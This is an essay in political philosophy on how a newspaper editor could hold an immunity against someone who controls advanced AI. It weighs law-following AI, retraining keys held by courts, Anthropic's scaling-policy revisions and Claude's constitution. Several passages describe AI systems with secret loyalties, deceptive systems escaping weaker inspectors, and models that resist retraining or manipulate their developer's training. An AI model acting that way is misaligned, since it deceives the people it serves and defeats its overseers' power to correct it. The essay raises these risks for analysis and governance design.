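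A favourable ruling will not help her if everyone ignores it, as the general at Fort McHenry ignored Taney's writ. When the controller orders the printing works to stop, someone or something has to treat the order as having no effect. AI might be better at this than people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws and refuse to break them for the people they serve. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* presents this as a way to prevent lawless government action. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that agents which accepted the law as a standard for their own conduct would comply even without the threat of punishment, which would meet the objection in Lawfare.

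Law-following AI can uphold an immunity the editor already has, but it cannot create one. If the controller has the legal power to revoke her liberty, a law-following police robot will accept the revocation and may well help to enforce it, as an honest constable would have removed Cowell from the racecourse. If the controller can change the rule, the robot will follow the new rule, and if he runs the court, it will follow the court's rulings. Someone could also deceive the robot. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems often have less context than people, so a controller might get a forbidden order carried out by telling the system that the editor had agreed to close.

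Even if the systems at the printing works refuse, the controller could retrain them overnight or replace them with systems that obey. Nixon could dismiss officials who refused, but he had to find willing successors, and the public could see him doing it. A controller might be able to replace software easily and without the public noticing.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its AI model Claude, illustrates the difficulty. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model that had fully absorbed this might refuse such a request, but Anthropic could write a different document and train a different model. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026)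 complain that constitutional language can obscure who holds the power to shape an AI system's behaviour.

A rule against retraining the systems would not be enough, because the controller could still retrain them in fact, even if the law gave the retraining no effect. But making retraining impossible for everyone would be dangerous, since the systems might have faults that need correcting. It would be better if the controller could not retrain them without the cooperation of somebody he does not control, such as a court that holds one of two keys, so that he no longer had full control of the systems.

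Finally, the editor could lose her newspaper without realising that anyone had taken it. Lazar describes how computer systems can make unwanted behaviour impossible, where a law would only penalise it. The controller might leave her liberty to publish in place while his delivery system fails to deliver a tenth of her copies, and then a fifth, and she would see only that sales were falling. This obstructs her without revoking anything, so her immunity has to protect a claim against obstruction as well as her liberty.

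Secrecy could also hide a failure in the other safeguards. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while serving one person. They thought the deceptive systems of 2025 were crude and easy to detect, but an outside inspector with weaker AI might fail to detect more advanced ones. The editor therefore needs records that the controller cannot alter and access to someone who can understand them.

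### A power to demand reasons

Records are of little use to the editor if nobody has to explain them to her. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses Hohfeld's terms to describe the power she lacks. On its account, a person who is answerable for something has a liability, and other people have the corresponding power to oblige that person to justify what happened.

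Their own example is much more modest than the case of someone who controls advanced AI. The head of a research group has an AI agent that handles her correspondence, and over several weeks it turns down so many meetings that a student is left without supervision. The student has the power to demand an answer from the head, who may justify what happened, offer an excuse, deny that the agent caused it, or apologise. The student has this power even if the head did nothing wrong in setting up the agent, and even if she can no longer reconstruct why it acted as it did.

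Baum and colleagues say that the student can use this power only if the people running the system recognise that he is entitled to an answer and he has access to a record of what the agent did. Similarly, if the editor has recognised standing and can see the delivery records, she can ask why a thousand copies never arrived, and the controller then has a duty to tell her.

A power to demand reasons lets the editor start an inquiry when she suspects a breach but cannot yet prove it. An immunity makes certain acts of the controller ineffective, but it gives her no way to act on a suspicion. The reasons given may also be useful to others, such as a judge, or an engineer who had believed that he was repairing a fault.

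The power to demand reasons does not include a power to reverse the decision. The controller might truthfully answer that he dislikes the newspaper, and that would discharge his duty to explain. He might also lie. The editor also needs an immunity to protect her power to demand reasons, because a controller who can cancel her standing to ask can stop answering whenever the questions become awkward.

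Baum and colleagues are mainly concerned with moral answerability, which does not depend on a court. A controller could therefore owe the editor an explanation even after he had abolished every procedure for demanding one. She would have a further grievance if he refused, but the duty alone would not make him explain.

### The case against a single controller

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), one school of thought holds that whoever controlled a superintelligent AI could forcibly stop rival programmes and subvert existing political and military authority. Many people doubt that any single party will gain this much control, and critics of this view expect AI to spread more gradually, among many competitors.

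The record up to 2025 partly supports the critics. Davidson and colleagues cite a data set of the AI models that cost the most to train, in which four groups produced the models from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty produced the later ones. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever ranked first on one demanding test of scientific knowledge, but many other developers were close behind the leaders on such tests.

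Latecomers can also catch up. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard was falling by a factor of three each year, so less well-funded groups could often match a leading model after a year or two. One of their examples is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. A controller could not retrain copies that other people keep on their own machines.

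Employers may also be slow to adopt AI. Even Davidson and colleagues expect automation to be gradual because firms will need time to fit AI into their work. The necessary AI may also be a long way off. In a 2023 survey of experts that they cite, the median forecast for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition used. But those forecasts are three years old, and AI has advanced quickly since.

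All this is some reason to doubt that a single controller will emerge soon, but it is a weaker guide to later developments. Public rankings leave out models that companies keep for internal use. Davidson and colleagues themselves think the number of leading developers is more likely to shrink than to grow, because costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and AI may speed up AI research. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates this research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years had brought before. If that happened, a four-month lead would be very large.

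Slow adoption by ordinary firms is also only partly reassuring, because a ruler can do a great deal with just the army and the police. Competition between developers around the world might not help an editor in a small country. Even if twenty companies sold excellent AI, her president could buy systems from several of them and have them all obey him.

### If power stays divided

An immunity against any one party would be much easier to arrange if several parties controlled advanced AI. One company could run the police's systems, another the court's, and a third could keep the records. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

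But dividing power does not always make people more secure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI power is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold the powerful to account. The editor's security depends on how power is divided. Suppose three companies supply her printing, payments and deliveries, she cannot replace any of them, and each can close the newspaper by cutting her off. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, her risk is about 3 per cent, or about three times the risk with one such company. If instead all three have to agree before anyone can cut her off, her risk is one in a million.

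The second figure holds only if the companies decide independently. If they all rely on copies of the same model for advice, or all want the same government contract, the chance that they agree could be close to 1 per cent. She would also be safer in the first arrangement if she could easily change suppliers, since she would then lose a few days' sales rather than her newspaper if a company cut her off.

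## Which grants by such a controller could confer immunity

An editor who can easily change suppliers has little need for immunity against any one of them. If one controller supplies everything she uses, her security depends on whether he can give her anything he could not later take back. He might offer her a permission, a promise, limits on his AI systems, a law that binds him, or a share of the machines. AI companies already make weaker versions of most of these grants. None of them is a controller of advanced AI, but the terms they chose, and how they later acted on them, are the best evidence available.

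### Permission to use a service

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between AI models from several companies. OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years when Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end the contract. It proposed to cut off access on 12 November and said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. It explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his company xAI had violated those terms.

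OpenAI cancelled under a clause that let it do so within a limited time after Cursor changed hands. It did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking the terms. So Cursor had a liberty to use the models and presumably a claim that OpenAI supply them, but its sale to SpaceX gave OpenAI a power to end both. OpenAI pointed out that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for. This suggests that it could have given less, in which case part of Cursor's eleven weeks' notice depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

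Programmers who used Cursor were in a weaker position, because either company could end their access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) noted that Cursor was free to end it before the proposed date. But programmers could pay OpenAI directly and connect their own accounts to some of Cursor's features, or use another company's model. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) quotes a post in which he still objected that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business".

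OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how people use its models and their outputs. Little else about the terms is public, so it is unclear what power to cancel OpenAI has kept.

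Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports unconfirmed guesses about why OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue from a popular tool before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have hoped that OpenAI would rent its data centres. If so, Cursor kept its access because each side wanted something from the other. A controller who ran most of an economy would want very little from the editor, so the editor could not expect to bargain her way back into his printing works.

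OpenAI had a respectable reason to want a power to cancel, since a supplier that can never cut off a customer may be unable to stop that customer from misusing what it supplies. The controller could give the editor a better permission by limiting his power to cancel it to cases of misuse that an outside arbitrator had confirmed. An ordinary permission does not meet even the basic requirement for an immunity, which is a rule under which the controller has no power to stop the editor.

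### A published pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the original policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Under the original policy, Anthropic would have to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

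Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed the thresholds for stronger safeguards. Governments had been slow to act. One company might also be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. RAND had reported that its highest standard for protecting models from theft was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, identify the main justification as a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused and its competitors did not, less careful companies might take the lead. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would be so expensive.

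Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It replaced the pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, a list of public goals that it said were not "hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought it better to be honest about this. They also point out that earlier versions had an escape clause in a footnote. By the second version, the clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

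Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but said the company had always been able to revise the policy. In a comment on the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. He thought that nobody has committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also regretted the loss of firm commitments, but thought withdrawing one openly showed more integrity than breaking it silently later.

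A company can be bound by its own policy until it changes that policy, like the king who banned hunting in spring, so the reader on LessWrong slightly overstates the point. Anthropic says its old policy did push it to develop the better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it put into use in May 2025. But the reader is right about the cases that matter most. A promise to pause is most valuable when the company would lose a lot by pausing, which is also when it has most reason to rewrite the promise. Anthropic rewrote its own promise before reaching the levels at which the safeguards would have been hardest to provide.

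If the controller publishes a pledge never to close a newspaper, he gives himself at most a duty. It is doubtful that the editor has a matching claim, because the controller addressed the pledge to everybody and asked for nothing in return. Hobbes's maxim that whoever can bind can release was a bad argument about the market charter, which had a grantee, but it fits this pledge, because if no one else holds a claim, no one else has to agree before the controller releases himself.

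Some of Anthropic's critics would say that the pledge did have grantees. Another commenter on LessWrong wrote that people had relied on it in making career decisions, though Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. If those people had a moral claim, Anthropic may have wronged them, as the racecourse company may have wronged Cowell. Anthropic still had the power to change its policy, and used it. According to its log of later changes, Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In Hohfeld's terms, it has replaced a duty to pause with a liberty to pause, and it is equally at liberty to carry on.

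Flexibility may well be a virtue in a safety policy, since a company that learns more about a risk ought to be able to change its methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, took effect less than five months after version 3.0. But the editor needs a pledge that the controller cannot change, because a rule in her favour that he could revise every few weeks would not give her an immunity.

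### A pledge that several parties make together

Anthropic's main complaint was that it could not keep its pledge alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

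In a joint pledge, each party makes a promise to the others, so at least somebody can complain if one of them breaks it. A joint pledge can also weaken the motive for breaking it. A company that would lose $500 million by delaying a model alone might lose only $50 million if its rivals delayed theirs too.

However, a joint pledge may be more fragile than a single one. Suppose each of six companies has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, and the others will leave if one does. The chance that the pledge survives the year is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74 per cent, whereas a company that pledged alone and ignored its rivals would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping its pledge. The parties can also release each other. If six companies and a president agree to drop a promise, a member of the public who was relying on it has no say in the decision.

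If the external auditor can see the controller's records and may publish its findings, the editor has a better chance of learning that his delivery system has been losing her newspapers. But an auditor's report does not void the controller's orders. For that, the editor would still need a binding rule and a judge to apply it.

### Limits written into the AI

The controller could instead train his systems to refuse certain orders, even when he gives them. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is the best-known attempt to do this. It tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

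The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may decline to take part in something it judges wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid retraining. This holds even if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Claude should then stop helping and become passive, but still not resist retraining.

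A limit like this is not a disability under ordinary law, because the constitution does not take away any of Anthropic's legal powers. If Claude refuses an order, Anthropic lacks only the practical ability to get Claude to do the work. But the constitution can also be treated as a system of rules in its own right. Under those rules, an instruction from Anthropic normally gives Claude a reason to act, but an instruction to help with an illegitimate seizure of power does not, so Anthropic has a disability within that system. Because Anthropic also writes the rules, the four-step argument about lasting immunity implies that the disability lasts only until Anthropic changes them.

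When a parliament repeals one of its own statutes, the repeal takes effect when parliament says so, but a new constitution does not alter a model that Anthropic has already trained. Someone has to retrain that model or train another, which takes time and usually many people. Suppose fifty engineers would have to take part, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of telling the press. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work and only three engineers had to know, it would be about 6 per cent. So the difficulty of retraining will offer less protection as companies automate AI research.

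Anthropic has a serious reason for not wanting the model itself to resist retraining. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy added a category of catastrophic risk in which a model with access to sensitive systems manipulates how its developer trains or deploys later models. A model that would resist retraining to preserve a good limit might also do so to preserve a bad one, and people may be unable to tell in advance which kind of limit they have trained into it. A second key held by a court avoids this danger.

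Anthropic's published goals include measures to ensure that Claude follows its constitution. They also include central records of all critical work on its models, which AI would search for signs of wrongdoing by employees or other AI systems. These records might well expose an engineer who secretly tried to remove the limit, but they offer much less protection against the company's leaders, who could stop keeping them.

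### A statute that binds the controller

A legislature can make a rule that the controller has no power to change, which he cannot do himself by making promises. He might support the law, or even ask for it, but the legislators would enact it and only they could repeal it.

Existing AI laws mostly create duties. Williams and Freund note that safety frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, which require developers to publish such frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer must also follow its published framework, and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But it may change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

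A statute may also protect people against a different event from the one that threatens them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) describes European rules that let customers leave a cloud provider on two months' notice and take their data with them. It is unclear whether these rules cover AI models. Even if they do, they give Cursor's European users a power to end the relationship but no immunity against OpenAI's ending it.

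A better statute for the editor would void any order to close her newspaper, bar the controller from retraining the police robots without a court's consent, and give the court one of the two keys needed to retrain them. On paper, this could satisfy every requirement for an immunity, but in practice that would depend on whether the court or the controller needs the other more.

Suppose first that the controller depends on the state. His company needs the state's electricity grid, its courts to collect what he is owed, and its permission to build data centres, while the state's police and tax offices could manage without him. If he ignores the statute, the state can fine him, cut off his electricity or arrest him. He will probably obey, and the editor's immunity will be genuine in the sense that the editor can rely on officials to uphold it.

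Now suppose that his systems run the police and collect £1 billion in taxes every day. The legislature has the same legal powers as before, but if it fines him £50 million, he can let tax collection fail for a morning, and the state will lose several times as much as it gains. Even without a threat, legislators who know what he could do may ask his opinion before they vote, and repeal the statute when he says it is causing technical difficulties. He then has great influence over the legislators, though he still has no legal power to repeal the statute himself.

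OpenAI says that under its agreement with the US Department of War, it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", the layers of software that restrict how its models behave. It also runs the models in the cloud and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI presents this as a way to protect its limits on what the military may do with the models, and it could well prevent some abuses. But a government that relied on such a system for essential work would also depend on the company that could alter it.

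The United States is not in that position, since it has other suppliers and a very large human army. If it ever automated that army, a president with full control of the systems could order them to act against citizens, and a company with full control could disable them or turn them to its own purposes. This is another reason to divide the keys so that neither could change the systems without the other.

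A legislature can best pass such a statute before it depends on the controller, while he still has to accept its terms. It could then limit how much of the state's work any one supplier may do. A legislature that waits until his systems run the tax offices may need his cooperation to pass the law.

### Handing over the capacity

The controller's most generous grant would be to give other people the means to refuse or resist him. He might give the editor the printing works, elected local councils the police robots, and a court one of the keys for retraining the robots. The recipients would get the liberties, claims and powers of owners, and an immunity against his taking the machines back. They would also have some physical ability to keep them.

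*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) offers one view of who should receive such powers. Drawing on sixteenth- and seventeenth-century Protestant political thought, Mei and Broyde argue that AI systems exercise public power when they allocate welfare or decide somebody's legal status, and that the people subject to this power must authorise it. They would let tribal governments, tenants' councils and other local bodies accept or reject AI systems in their own areas. They would also give individuals a right to resist systems that intrude on their conscience. A credible threat of interference would be enough to trigger this right, even without actual harm. This is close to the republican view that people can be unfree before anyone interferes with them.

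A legal power to refuse a system is worth little to people who cannot manage without it. A tenants' council may vote to reject the landlord's AI system, but if that system also controls the heating, the tenants may reverse their decision in winter unless they have a boiler that works without it.

A controller can easily hand over too little to confer immunity. Reflection, an American start-up, develops open-source AI, which other people can run themselves. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection agreed to pay $150 million a month, from July 2026 through 2029, to use chips in a SpaceX data centre. The payments would total $6.3 billion over the full term, but after the first three months either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX's AI business ended it, people who had already downloaded a Reflection model could keep it, but Reflection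 might have nowhere to train the next one. A controller who gave the editor a copy of his best model and rented her the computers to run it would similarly keep an important power, because he could end the rental.

Even a gift of both might lose its value with time. If the controller kept improving his own models while hers stayed the same, he might eventually find a way around her defences. A lasting transfer would have to include the means to keep up, such as access to new research, chips and electricity.

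Handing over weapons is more obviously dangerous, because a council that can resist the controller with police robots can also use them against its neighbours or its own citizens. Keys are safer, since a key-holder can block a change without being able to make one, but the protection depends on how many key-holders must agree. Suppose five institutions each hold a key, and the controller has an independent 20 per cent chance of winning over each of them for an improper change. He succeeds about 0.03 per cent of the time if all five must agree, and about 6 per cent of the time if three are enough.

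The controller should not need all five keys for every change. Suppose the systems have a dangerous fault, and each institution has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a repair. If all five must agree, they will block the repair about 23 per cent of the time. If three are enough, they will block it about 0.1 per cent of the time. A sensible arrangement might require three keys to shut a system down or repair an urgent fault, and all five to remove a limit on what the controller may order it to do. Someone other than the controller should then decide which kind of change is being proposed.

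Capacity alone does not give anyone an immunity. Even with strong doors and her own printing press, the editor has no immunity if the law still lets the controller revoke her liberty to publish. She is in the same position as the camper whom the lone farmer cannot remove. A transfer can meet all the requirements only if it comes with a rule that denies the controller the power to revoke, and with judges outside his control to apply it.

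### Whether the immunity would still be his gift

Suppose the controller does all of this. He gives up the machines, the keys, the records and the judges, and a constitution that he cannot amend protects the editor's liberty to publish. Someone might still object that she has her freedom only because he was generous:

1. If a person has an immunity only because somebody chose to give it to her, her security depends on his will.
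2. A person whose security depends on someone's will is not independent of him.
3. The editor has her immunity only because the controller chose to give it to her.
4. So she is not independent of him.

Someone who thinks origin does not matter can accept the second and third premises and reject the first. If a stranger gives a man a kidney that saves his life, his life depends on her will before the operation, because she could change her mind. Afterwards it does not, because she cannot take the kidney back. She is still the cause of his survival, but he does not need to stay on good terms with her. Similarly, the editor's security depended on the controller's will until the controller completed the transfer, and after that it depends on other people.

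Comparing her with a second editor across the border can show whether the origin of a liberty matters. The second editor's liberty to publish is older than the controller and was never in his power. The two countries now have the same laws, equally independent judges and equally good machines. Neither editor would gain anything by flattering him or lose anything by insulting him. It is hard to see how the first editor is less free today.

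A defender of the first premise could reply that the controller chose the terms. Perhaps he protected newspapers but not trade unions, or gave the keys to institutions he expected to be friendly. This is a serious objection to what he gave and to whom, and the union's members may have no immunity at all. But the editor still has hers if the controller met the conditions. He has not met them if he left her judges secretly dependent on him.

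Mei and Broyde's view suggests replying instead that people should authorise the powers that govern them and should not have to receive their freedom from someone who never had a right to withhold it. On this view, the controller was more like a thief returning a wallet than a stranger donating a kidney, so the editor owes him no gratitude and may have a grievance about the years in which he could have closed her newspaper. She and her fellow citizens may also want to ratify the new constitution themselves, so that its authority comes from them. But none of this implies that he still has power over her.

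The Roman practice of freeing slaves shows when origin does matter. A freed slave usually still owed his former master respect, and often several days' work a year. He was not fully independent because his master had kept some claims against him. If the controller's grant required the editor to print his speeches, or let him take back the keys if she proved ungrateful, the first premise would be true in her case. But it would be true because of what he kept, and someone who had never owned her newspaper could dominate her by acquiring the same claims.

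The dispute over the first premise is therefore about whether "depends" refers to how the editor got her immunity or to what could now end it. The second reading seems right, because an immunity concerns what others have the power to change. On that reading, Canada and South Africa could also become immune against Britain even though their independence began with British consent.

Defenders of the first premise have a much stronger case before the transfer is complete. Suppose the controller hands over one key a year for five years, and once he has finished, any change to the systems will require all five. He can stop after the fourth year or demand a favour for the last key. He may also have secretly kept a copy of a key. Until the transfer is complete, the editor has good reason to be careful about what she prints about him, and she may not be able to tell when it is complete.
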